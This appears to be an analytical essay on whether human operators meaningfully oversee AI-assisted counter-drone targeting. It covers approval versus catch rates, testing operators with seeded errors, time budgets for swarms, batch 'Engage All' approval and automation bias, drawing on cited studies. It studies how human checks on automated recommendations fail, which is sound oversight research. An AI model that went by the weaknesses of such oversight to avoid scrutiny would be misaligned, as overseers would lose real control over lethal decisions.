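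A commander may also decide before the attack, for example by ordering operators to approve a shot at any track that crosses an inner boundary and is not on the friendly flight list. An operator who checks the boundary and the list is making a decision, though a narrow one. Finding the track on the list would change the operator's answer, but a radio call from a pilot would not, unless the order allowed for it. If the order is to accept whatever the software proposes, the operator makes no decision, and any judgment was the commander's. The same four conditions then apply to the commander, who needs evidence of how often the software is wrong, time to study that evidence, another option, and a willingness to have given a different order if the test results had been worse.

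In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, Davidovic (2022) describes how commanders make this kind of judgment in advance when using Aegis, a weapon system that can engage over 100 targets at once. The commander chooses "doctrines" that set how much Aegis may do on its own against each type of threat. Davidovic doubts there is a significant moral difference between picking out one target and defining a group of targets in advance from equally good data. She judges the two arrangements by which works better in practice.

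### Why approval rates mislead

A military can't reliably find rubber-stamping by counting how often operators approve. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. Operator A approves all 1,000. Operator B rejects 16 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. Operator C rejects 26 at random without looking at the evidence, and so has the same approval rate as B.

| Operator | Approval rate | Catch rate | Right recommendations rejected | Correct answers overall |
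|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 of 980 | 98.0% |
| B | 97.4% | 80% | 10 of 980 | 98.6% |
| C (on average) | 97.4% | about 3% | about 25 of 980 | about 95.5% |

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects. A and B differ by 80 percentage points in catch rate but by only 2.6 in approval rate, and B and C have the same approval rate. The difference in catch rate is also hard to see from overall accuracy, because the recommendations are right so often that an operator who approved all of them would be 98% accurate.

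The catch rate can also mislead if nobody counts the correct recommendations that the operator rejects. An operator who rejected everything would catch every error but leave the base undefended. B's ten mistaken rejections let ten drones keep coming, at least until B accepted another recommendation. Whether avoiding 16 mistakes is worth that depends on what the software got wrong, since firing at a friendly helicopter is much worse than aiming a jammer at a drone it can't affect.

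Approval rates also rise when the software improves. If the software made only two errors per 1,000 recommendations and B remained just as good at spotting errors, B would reject about 12 recommendations and approve 98.8%. About ten of those 12 rejections would be mistakes, compared with ten of 26 before. A commander who reviewed B's rejections would see that most were mistaken and might tell B to trust the software more, although B's skill had not changed.

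*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends judging human review by override quality, escalation rates, near-miss reports, and later analysis of whether reviewers could have changed the outcome. These are better measures than approval rates, but a commander can't learn about the errors that operators approved from override quality. To calculate a catch rate, someone has to know which recommendations were wrong. Wreckage may show whose drone it was if anyone finds it, but people have little reason to look after an engagement that seemed to succeed.

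*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a 2020 study of child-welfare screening, examines a period when faulty software sometimes showed call workers miscalculated risk scores. The workers' decisions followed the correct scores, which they had not seen, more closely than the displayed ones. They accepted around 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for further action. They had other information about each case and were using it. This shows that people don't always follow a wrong score, though these workers did not have to decide within seconds, as an operator stopping a drone might.

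### Testing with seeded errors

A checklist is a cheap way to assess human oversight. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) give sample items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has had adequate training. They warn that a system could pass such a checklist even if its overseers were ineffective. The alternative is to observe whether overseers detect and override wrong outputs. This costs more and requires expertise in experiments, and the findings may not carry over from one setting to another.

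Examiners can test whether an operator's approvals are decisions by inserting deliberately wrong recommendations into an exercise. One might label a returning friendly drone as hostile, and another might propose a gun when a helicopter is behind the target. The operator must be able to discover the error. If the flight list, camera and radio all give no hint of it, examiners can't use a miss to assess the operator's judgment. Matched pairs test responsiveness more directly. The operator sees the same track and recommendation twice, hours apart, with orange bands visible in only one of the camera images. An operator who approves both isn't using the camera to decide.

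An operator can also check carefully and still look for the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised AI agents whose work contained planted defects. In one task, the program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a sensible test with cancelled charges could not have revealed the problem. Similarly, zooming in to confirm that an object is a quadcopter does not show whose it is.

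Airports have used this method for decades, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the principle back to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection. Threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was a fake. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more of the fakes were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers carried in their bags.

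Screeners scored higher on the fakes than on the real items, however, so a screener who catches 90% of fakes will probably miss more than 10% of real threats. One reason may be that some fakes are recognizable as fakes. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that 34% of the images contained visible artefacts or showed an unrealistic scenario. Seeded tracks could have the same flaw, for instance if simulated drones flew more smoothly than real ones.

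A good score is stronger evidence when the test includes more seeded errors. If an operator misses a share $m$ of errors, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-m)^n$. With $m$ at 5% and $n$ at 60, this is about 4.6%. Sixty trials without a miss therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is no higher than about 5%. At the same confidence level, ten trials without a miss show only that the rate is no higher than about 26%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. With 20 seeded errors, B's measured catch rate of 80% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

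Ranking individuals also takes many trials. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. That is enough for a first indication, but they recommend 0.8 if the score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, and reaching 0.8 took 214 fake threats on average. A counter-drone unit could instead give 20 operators three seeded errors each, but the 60 results would measure the unit as a whole and could hide a few very weak operators.

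If 2% of recommendations are seeded errors, an exercise needs 3,000 recommendations to include 60 errors. At one recommendation every ten seconds, the exercise takes more than eight hours of continuous work. Examiners can shorten it by seeding a higher proportion of errors, but Buser and colleagues note that people detect rare targets less often than common ones. An operator who catches every error when one recommendation in five is wrong may do much worse when only one in fifty is wrong.

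Seeding errors during live operations would test operators under real conditions, but it could also kill someone. The software would have to block the order whenever an operator approved a seeded error, and if that block failed, a gun could fire at a friendly aircraft. A fake track could also spread over data links to units that don't know about the test. Even an operator who caught the error would lose several seconds, perhaps while a real drone was approaching. Seeding errors is easier at airports, where screening can pause. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes a US system that stops the conveyor belt when a screener misses a fake threat, notifies the screener that the threat was fictional, and directs the screener to search the bag.

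Tests may also change how operators treat real warnings. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see projected fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. A counter-drone operator might likewise dismiss a strange recommendation as another test. Simulators and replays of recorded attacks avoid most of these dangers. On a live site, examiners could limit seeding to periods when another crew is defending the base and the test console is physically disconnected from its weapons.

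### The rubber-stamp argument

Critics of operator approval make an argument with three premises:

1. Operators have too little time to check each recommendation.
2. The software is usually right.
3. People tend to miss rare errors.

The argument's conclusion is that approval filters out few of the software's errors. Its premises support each other because, when the software is accurate, its errors are rare and a busy operator can reasonably skip the check.

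In Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues that operators shouldn't second-guess individual shots. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Defenders of human approval say that people on the spot can read contextual cues that no one can codify. Santoro replies that if the cues are systematic enough to guide a person, designers could in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the person is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He answers the objection that combat is too novel for software by asking why one person under extreme pressure would do better with a situation that defeats a model trained on extensive data. He wants commanders and designers to settle the balance between missed threats and mistaken shots beforehand, and operators to watch for signs that the whole system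 is going wrong.

Santoro's argument is aimed at the operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". It is strong against an operator who sees only the software's tracks, and weaker against one who has just heard from a friendly pilot by radio. The pilot's report is a systematic cue, but only the operator can act on it until a designer connects it to the software.

Davidovic argues that operators' control can be illusory even when they have enough time and a good explanation. Developers test weapons with operators in place and change the interface when the results are poor. She imagines testers who wrongly distrust a targeting system whenever an object that only looks like a school bus appears near a legitimate target. The developers remove the misleading information, and the testers then correctly agree with the system more often. But that information might have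 made an operator stop when the bus was real, so a change that improves test results can also remove evidence that a deliberate decision requires.

Discussions of rubber-stamping often draw on Israel's targeting in Gaza. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) cites reports that some soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target from a list of 37,000. *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that some AI systems reduce the human role to a "nominal input". The Gaza case is only partly relevant to drone defence. Commanders can often relieve the time pressure created by a long target list by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets, but an operator facing an incoming drone has to decide before it arrives.

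People who largely accept the diagnosis propose different remedies. Santoro would move judgment to an earlier stage. Bode and Watts, who conclude that human control over air defence has become "meaningless" in some situations, want international law to require the conditions for real control. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation writes that "operators approve rather than decide", but it still wants a person to authorise lethal engagements and proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for the decision. Its proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, so much counter-drone work could be exempt.

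The rubber-stamp argument concludes that approval filters out few errors, but this may be because operators miss most of them or because the software makes few. If software makes two errors in 1,000 recommendations, even a perfect operator stops only two bad shots, but one of them might have hit a helicopter with six people aboard. The argument is a good reason not to make approval the main safeguard, but it doesn't show that removing approval would make anyone safer. That depends on how the harm operators prevent by catching errors compares with the harm approval causes through delays and mistaken rejections.

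### Accountability and restraint

Another reply is that approval has purposes besides catching errors. Davidovic lists responsibility and dignity, along with safety and precision, among the usual reasons for human control. Under approval by consent, a particular person authorises each shot. If a gun brings down a police helicopter, investigators can ask that person what was on the screen and why it seemed enough to justify firing. An operator who expects to be asked has a reason to check the screen carefully.

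Requiring approval also limits the harm a fault can do, because the system can't fire faster than someone approves the shots. Suppose a bad software update labels 40 friendly drones as hostile, and the operator has only a 10% chance of spotting each error but stops everything after spotting one. If the chances are independent, the operator approves about nine bad shots on average instead of 40, and the chance of approving all 40 is only 1.5%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because an operator who trusts the labels completely might approve all 40. With batch approval, a single press could authorise every shot.

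Holding an operator accountable is unfair if they had no real chance to prevent the mistake. Douer and Meyer use the established term "moral crumple zones" for people who bear the moral and legal responsibility when a system fails, even though they may have been unable to cope with it. Sterz and colleagues tie moral responsibility to the same power, knowledge and self-control they require for effective oversight. On that view, an approval given without evidence or time provides neither effective oversight nor real accountability. An operator who had a clear camera image, ten spare seconds and permission to hold fire, but never looked at the image, is fairly answerable for the result. If the image was missing, more of the responsibility lies with whoever designed the console or put it into service. Santoro would extend the military's existing distinctions between mistake, negligence and intentional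 wrongdoing to these people.

Operators may also feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight that involved a drone crash. Participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. Operators who feel this way about their approvals may have little reason to hesitate before the next one.

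Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a US congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At the same hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether anyone can audit an AI system's decisions afterwards. Auditing an approval would require a recording of the operator's screen as well as a log of names and times, so that investigators could see whether the screen had shown anything that should have changed the operator's decision.

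## How much time the operator has

Time is one of the four conditions for a deliberate approval, and a rough calculation shows that the operator may have little of it. Suppose a drone flies towards a base at 40 metres per second. A radar detects it 4 km away, and the defenders must stop it before it comes within 1 km. It covers those 3 km in 75 seconds. The sensors and software need 20 seconds to track and classify it, and an interceptor drone needs another 20 to reach it. That leaves the operator 35 seconds to decide. If ten such drones arrive together and one operator handles them all, the operator has an average of 3.5 seconds for each.

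As a formula, the time left to decide is

$$t_{\text{decide}} = \frac{R_{\text{detect}} - R_{\text{stop}}}{v} - t_{\text{classify}} - t_{\text{effector}}$$

where $R_{\text{detect}}$ is the distance at detection, $R_{\text{stop}}$ the distance by which the defenders must stop the drone, and $v$ its speed. The last two terms are the time for tracking and classification and the time the effector needs to work. The software's own planning time, a quarter of a second in Northrop's case, is too short to matter here.

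### What changes the budget most

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Case | Time to reach 1 km | Time to decide | Per drone, for ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 75 s | 35 s | 3.5 s |
| Drone flies at 20 m/s | 150 s | 110 s | 11 s |
| Drone flies at 51 m/s | 58 s | 18 s | 1.8 s |
| Radar detects it at 3 km | 50 s | 10 s | 1 s |
| Radar detects it at 6 km | 125 s | 85 s | 8.5 s |
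| Interceptor needs 10 s | 75 s | 45 s | 4.5 s |
| Jammer works in 2 s | 75 s | 53 s | 5.3 s |

The operator's time depends most on detection range. Cutting the range by 10% reduces that time by 10 seconds, while a drone that flies 10% faster reduces it by about 7 and an interceptor that takes 10% longer reduces it by 2. Because classification and the interceptor's flight take a fixed 40 seconds, any loss of warning time comes entirely out of the operator's share. If the radar doesn't detect the drone until it is 2.6 km away, or the drone flies at 75 metres per second, the operator has no time left.

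The speed in the example is realistic. Drones under 20 pounds fly slower than 100 knots, or about 51 metres per second, according to Shephard Media's *Northrop counters UAS in Black Dart*. The detection range and the interceptor's flight time are invented, and both would vary widely between sites. The example allows 75 seconds to detect, classify, escalate and respond, which may be generous. *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems* (Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere, 2026) says that operators in many high-risk scenarios may have only "a few tens of seconds" for all of this. The example also assumes that the operator needs nobody's permission. Most EU countries reserve active measures against drones for the military or specialised police, so an airport operator may have to call someone, and a 20-second call would leave 15 seconds.

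An engineer quoted in Lockheed Martin's *C-UAS Challenge* says that a swarm might leave "only seconds between each critical decision". Lockheed sells software for this problem, but the estimate is consistent with the arithmetic. Trials would give better figures. Doroftei and colleagues propose recording how long operators take to acknowledge an alert and to verify a track, and recommend testing systems with tens of tracks at once.

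The 3.5 seconds also depend on the drones arriving together. If they came five seconds apart, the operator would have about eight seconds for each, which is one reason for an attacker to coordinate the arrivals. A second operator or another 1.4 km of detection range would double the time per drone.

With a gun, the operator may no longer be the bottleneck. *AI-guided chain gun fires steerable bullets to shred drone swarms* (Szondy, 2026) describes Northrop's Raid Hunter, a 50 mm gun that fires up to 200 rounds a minute. At that rate, five rounds take about 1.5 seconds. Suppose each drone needs five rounds, turning to the next one takes two seconds, and the gun is effective only within 2 km. The drones take 25 seconds to fly from 2 km to 1 km, long enough for the gun to engage seven of the ten. The operator has 51 seconds between the end of classification and the seventh burst, and can best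 use them to choose which three drones to leave to another effector.

### Ten clicks or two

Working the console also takes time. Northrop reportedly says that AiON has an "Engage All" function that needs two clicks for a whole swarm instead of ten for each drone. The reports trace back to a May 2026 Defence Blog article, and Tadjdeh's article on Northrop's website does not mention the function. The idea is better documented in Northrop's announcement of the Advanced Battle Manager, which advertises a response to drone swarms "with a single button click on a mobile tablet" and is reproduced in COTS Journal's *A.I. enhancement creates faster decision-making with a single click*.

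If a click takes half a second, an operator who had to make ten clicks for each of ten drones would need 50 seconds but has only 35. Three drones would get no approval even if the operator spent all 35 seconds clicking. With two clicks for the whole group, the operator has 34 seconds left for looking. The table shows the time left per drone for these two designs and for a third with one click per drone.

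| Drones | Ten clicks each | One click each | Two clicks for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 s | 6.5 s | 6.8 s |
| 10 | none | 3 s | 3.4 s |
| 50 | none | 0.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 100 | none | none | 0.3 s |

For ten drones, most of the gain comes from removing clicks, and batching adds only 0.4 seconds per drone. A designer could therefore keep a separate approval for each drone without losing much time. For 50 drones, batching saves much more time, but 0.7 seconds is too short to examine anything. Unmanned Airspace's *Northrop Grumman introduces new AI-enabled C-UAS* reports that Northrop designed AiON to counter "hundreds and thousands of drones". Against a thousand, the operator can judge only the group, for instance by checking that no friendly flight is due from that direction.

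Whether fewer clicks help also depends on which ones the designer removes. If one of the ten clicks opened the camera image and another confirmed the "hostile" label, removing them saves a second but also removes two prompts for the operator to check the target.

The operator still has to decide how to divide the 34 seconds among the ten drones. Suppose that comparing a camera image with the list of friendly flights takes five seconds. An operator who gives each drone an equal 3.4 seconds completes no checks, while one who finishes each check before starting the next completes six. If one of the ten drones is friendly and the operator picks six at random, the chance of checking the friendly one is 60%. That chance would be higher if the display separated doubtful tracks from clear ones.

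The operator can also press both buttons in the first second without looking at anything. Batch approval frees time for judgment, but it also removes the need to deal with each drone separately, and a two-click procedure doesn't require the operator to use the time. The console's log can reveal some of these cases. An operator who approves a ten-drone plan one second after it appears can't have looked at each drone, although an approval after 30 seconds doesn't prove that the operator was looking.

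Approving a jammer early can leave time to try a second weapon. If the jammer starts after one second and has failed by the sixth, the operator still has 29 seconds to launch an interceptor, provided the drone was within the jammer's range when it started. If the jammer works with probability 0.8 and the interceptor with 0.9, and their failures are independent, trying both cuts the drone's chance of getting through to 2%, from 10% with the interceptor alone. Since mistaken jamming is usually less harmful than a mistaken shot, an operator could sensibly approve the jammer at once and spend the remaining time deciding about the interceptor.

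According to Northrop's announcement, the Advanced Battle Manager monitors the situation continuously and replans engagements as necessary, so an operator who spends 20 seconds reading a plan may press the button just after the software has changed it. The announcement does not state whether a changed plan needs a new approval. If it doesn't, the operator has authorised whatever the software proposes next, and some of the time spent checking the original plan was wasted.

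### How time pressure affects checking

A hurried operator may check a recommendation less before answering, or may check it, feel some doubt and follow the software anyway. Both lead people to accept more wrong recommendations, so researchers can't tell which happened from final answers alone. The evidence that time pressure reduces checking is more consistent than the evidence that it makes people more likely to defer to the software despite their doubts.

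Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) measured checking directly in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. They gave 45 novices X-ray images of bags, hid each image after a brief preview, and had them uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. One group had five seconds per bag and the other had ten. For half of the bags, an automated aid with 85% accuracy indicated whether the bag contained a gun or knife. Participants' accuracy was 83.7% with five seconds and 90.4% with ten. The hurried group searched faster but uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon. Most of their extra errors were missed weapons. Some of these may have been unfinished searches, because running out of time counted as clearing the bag.

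Rieger and colleagues found no sign that the group under time pressure relied more on the aid. They suggest that the pressure may have been too mild, and that participants had little reason to defer to an aid that was no better than they were. Participants were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it.

Participants who answered correctly took 2.8 seconds on average when there was a weapon and 5.3 when there was none, because they could stop searching as soon as they found one. An operator looking for the orange bands that mark a friendly drone has the same problem. In 3.4 seconds the operator might spot the bands if they are there, but could hardly be sure that they are missing, and their absence is what would justify the shot.

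Other experiments did find more deference under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) varied the time available and the reliability of an aid in a simulated search for targets with a drone. Participants under pressure depended on the aid more, which improved results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, report that Rice and Keller also found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried people complied and did as well as the aid or better. Tunstall and Rice showed that complying under pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find, presumably because people could find those by themselves.

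*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) has the clearest figures on wrong advice. Participants used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a workable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. In the second of two experiments, with 316 people, some saw a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and others saw no timer.

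| | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 66% | 51% |
| Accuracy with AI advice | 77% | 74% |
| Followed wrong or inferior advice | 41% | 59% |
| Time per puzzle with AI advice | 76 s | 41 s |

The AI's advice prevented most of the accuracy loss from the timer, but time pressure also made people worse at catching the AI's errors. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, while the Share of errors they caught fell from 59% to 41%, if an inferior recommendation counts as an error. Swaroop and colleagues also tested a version in which people answered first and saw the advice afterwards. Under the timer, these people followed bad advice 44% of the time instead of 59%, but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. An operator with 3.5 seconds per drone wouldn't have time to do this.

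*Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, by Tatasciore and Loft, uses the task closest to approving a weapon-target pairing. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an automated recommendation of which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and caught fewer of its errors, according to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, by Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025). Showing more of the basis for the recommendation, which also takes time to read, improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter time.

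Salatino and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels play drone operators and decide whether to attack, in either 4 or 15 seconds, with and without AI advice. The researchers report that the time limit had no effect on how often participants attacked. Participants felt slightly less responsible under time pressure, with ratings falling from 73 to 71 on a scale from −100 to 100, and about six points less responsible when the AI gave advice. Attack rates alone don't show whether people caught bad advice, but *Split-Second Decisions* included some obviously wrong advice in a similar task with cadets and officers. The AI made people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, and time pressure did not increase this effect.

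These results conflict less than they seem to. An obvious error may take only a second or two to notice, so four seconds can be enough, but the alien puzzles took people over a minute when nobody hurried them. In the Brussels experiment, participants also reviewed the scenario before the advice appeared, so they could form their own view first. The effect of a time limit probably depends on how long the check takes. If so, 3.5 seconds might be enough to notice a gun assigned to a drone directly in front of a fuel store, but not to find out whose drone it is. None of these experiments asked people to approve ten recommendations at once, which could well be harder.

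Habits formed under time pressure can also persist after the pressure ends. *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010) describes an experiment in which 72 students worked with a 95% reliable aid in two sessions. Those who had learned to comply with the aid in a hurried first session kept complying in the second, even though they had more time to overrule it. Similarly, in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it disappeared. A unit that trains mostly against dense swarms may therefore teach its operators to approve a weapon against a single drone in three seconds, even when they have 35 seconds to decide.

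### When deferring is the better choice

Following the software without a full check is sometimes the best an operator can do. Suppose the software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 recommendations, and a hurried glance leads the operator to doubt half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones. The operator then doubts 10 wrong recommendations and 98 right ones, so only about 9% of the doubts are justified. If the software were wrong in 200 of 1,000, the operator would doubt 100 wrong recommendations and 80 right ones, and more than half of the doubts would be justified. This fits the finding by Rice and colleagues that depending on an aid helps when it is reliable and hurts when it is unreliable.

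Even when an operator's doubts are right only 9% of the time, rejecting the weapon is better if a mistaken engagement would do more than about ten times as much harm as letting a hostile drone through. Jamming the wrong drone rarely does that much harm, so a hurried operator should usually approve the jammer. Shooting at what might be a crewed helicopter could easily do that much, unless the aircraft is heading for something like a crowded barracks.

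The operator may also be able to approve the other nine engagements and spend the remaining time on the doubtful one. At one click per drone, the nine approvals take 4.5 seconds, which leaves about 30 of the 35 seconds to check a camera image or make a radio call. But the operator would be trusting the software about those nine, which is reasonable only if earlier tests have shown that it is seldom wrong about similar drones.

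## Automation bias and its opposite

An operator might trust the software about nine drones to have more time for the tenth. This is reasonable while the software has a good record and nothing on the screen contradicts it. Automation bias is relying on the software beyond that point, and it produces two kinds of error.

A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. For example, the software labels a returning friendly drone as hostile and recommends the gun, and the operator accepts even though the camera image next to the label shows the base's own orange bands. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a drone approaches low over a marsh, the software classes it as a bird and recommends nothing, and the operator leaves it alone even though the camera shows rotors. Approval can't prevent omission errors because there is no recommendation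 to reject, so the catch rate doesn't measure them.

Skitka measured both kinds in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid sometimes wasn't. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18 of them. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

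Trained professionals make such errors too. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment in which an automated checklist told pilots in a simulator to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist, so the automation accounts for about two-thirds of the errors made with the automated checklist.

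### Why people rely on software too much

Researchers have proposed several causes of automation bias. One is saved effort, since accepting a recommendation takes half a second and checking it may take five. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 experiments with 19,774 participants, found that complex tasks and heavy workloads make people rely on AI more. In one of the experiments, on choosing job candidates, people who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions.

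Divided attention is another explanation for automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), an earlier review, found that people monitor automation less well when manual tasks compete with it. Skitka's students had to handle a joystick, and a counter-drone operator may have to answer a radio call. But Jovchevski and colleagues point out that automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, such as reading a medical scan, so divided attention can't be the whole explanation.

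People also learn to trust software that keeps being right. Romeo and Conti report that users tend to carry this trust over from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human teammates. An operator might therefore trust a new command program because the old one was good. But excessive trust doesn't explain Skitka's results. Her students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is. Telling operators the software's true error rate may therefore do little to make them check its recommendations, and could even make them check less.

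Shared responsibility may also contribute, if each crew member assumes that someone else, or the software, is checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation missed and to follow its wrong instructions. A second operator watching the same screen may therefore add little. The older counter-drone arrangement, in which a radar operator passed each contact to a camera operator, may have been a better check because the two used different sensors. Skitka and colleagues also found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

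Holding people accountable seems to help less than one might hope. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly test scenarios, and varied how far they held the pilots accountable. This had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful anyway. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that they had expected but that had not appeared. An operator's honest account of what was on the screen may be wrong in the same way, which is another reason to record the screen.

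The last proposed cause is that errors are rare. If the software is wrong once in 50 recommendations and each check takes five seconds, an operator spends 250 seconds on checks per error. Most checks only confirm that the software was right, and an operator who has done this for weeks may stop looking closely. Rare errors are also harder to notice, as the research on baggage screening found.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person never consults evidence that contradicts the machine, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers that evidence and follows the machine anyway. The desire to save effort and divided attention mostly explain the weak form, while misplaced trust can explain both.

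The strong form is harder to demonstrate. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and others in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's. This made the estimate worse in 38 cases and better in 29. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. It is hard to call every such change a bias when 29 of them were improvements. An unsure expert may sensibly defer to the software, and can't know beforehand which cases will turn out badly.

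### When following the software is not bias

An operator who approves a wrong recommendation shows automation bias only if there was evidence against the recommendation that the operator could reasonably have used. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count information that is technically available but too difficult to reach in practice. An operator with 3.5 seconds per drone, for example, can't reasonably use a camera image that takes three menus to open. They also don't count errors caused by an unreasonable workload as automation bias.

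By this standard, many wrong approvals in a ten-drone attack would not be automation bias. The distinction matters because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Training operators to be more sceptical might help if they ignore an image that is already on the screen. If they have no time to look at it, the defenders instead need more operators, earlier detection or fewer decisions per person.

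Reliance can also be justified when it leads to a mistake. If the software was right about 995 of 1,000 similar tracks in testing, and nothing on the screen looks unusual, an operator has good reason to accept its recommendation. But the test conditions have to resemble the operator's own. Results from a desert range with no friendly drones are a poor guide to the software's accuracy at a base where a friendly unit flies the same model as the enemy. An operator who knows this and still relies on the desert results is trusting the software too much.

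Orders and incentives can lead operators to approve the software's recommendations even if they don't trust it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the accuracy of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because the tools reduced their professional risk. A drone operator whose commanders investigate only missed drones has a similar incentive.

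Researchers disagree about whether automation bias includes accepting the software's recommendations because the organisation requires it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that the bias can come from the user, the design of the system, or the organisation's training, procedures and policies. A narrower definition that excludes the organisation's influence is more useful for assessing an operator, because an order to accept whatever the software proposes reflects the commander's judgment, not the operator's.

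### Why better software can lower the catch rate

When software becomes more accurate, operators may catch a smaller share of its errors but still let fewer errors through. In the hypothetical example below, an update removes four-fifths of the wrong recommendations, and operators then check less carefully.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 |
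| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 30 | 12 |
| Friendly drones labelled hostile (included above) | 10 | 10 |
| Friendly drones approved as targets | 3 | 6 |

The update cuts total errors from 30 to 12, mostly by removing harmless mistakes such as aiming a jammer at a drone that jamming doesn't affect. The software still misidentifies as many friendly drones as before. Because operators now catch a smaller share of errors of every kind, they approve twice as many shots at friendly drones.

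A smaller improvement in the software could even increase the number of errors operators approve. If the update only reduced wrong recommendations from 100 to 80, and the catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, operators would approve 40 errors instead of 30. In general, operators approve $e(1-c)$ errors, where $e$ is the number of wrong recommendations and $c$ is the catch rate. If an update leaves fewer than 30 wrong recommendations, operators will approve fewer errors than they did with the original software, even if they catch none.

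*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In Skitka's experiment, the aid prevented about 11 errors per student and caused about six. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students with the aid got 83.0 right on average and students without it got 71.9. On the other 12, students with the aid got only about 5.6 right, while the others got nearly all of them. The total scores were 88.7 out of 100 with the aid and 83.7 without it. The aid was worth having if all the errors were equally serious, but not if the ones it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented.

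### Rejecting correct advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgment. Suppose a program mistakes birds for drones six times in one morning. At noon it correctly labels a track as a hostile drone, but the operator, tired of false alarms, rejects the recommendation without opening the camera image, and the drone hits the fuel store. The crew of the USS Vincennes made a related mistake in 1988 when they disregarded correct information from their combat system.

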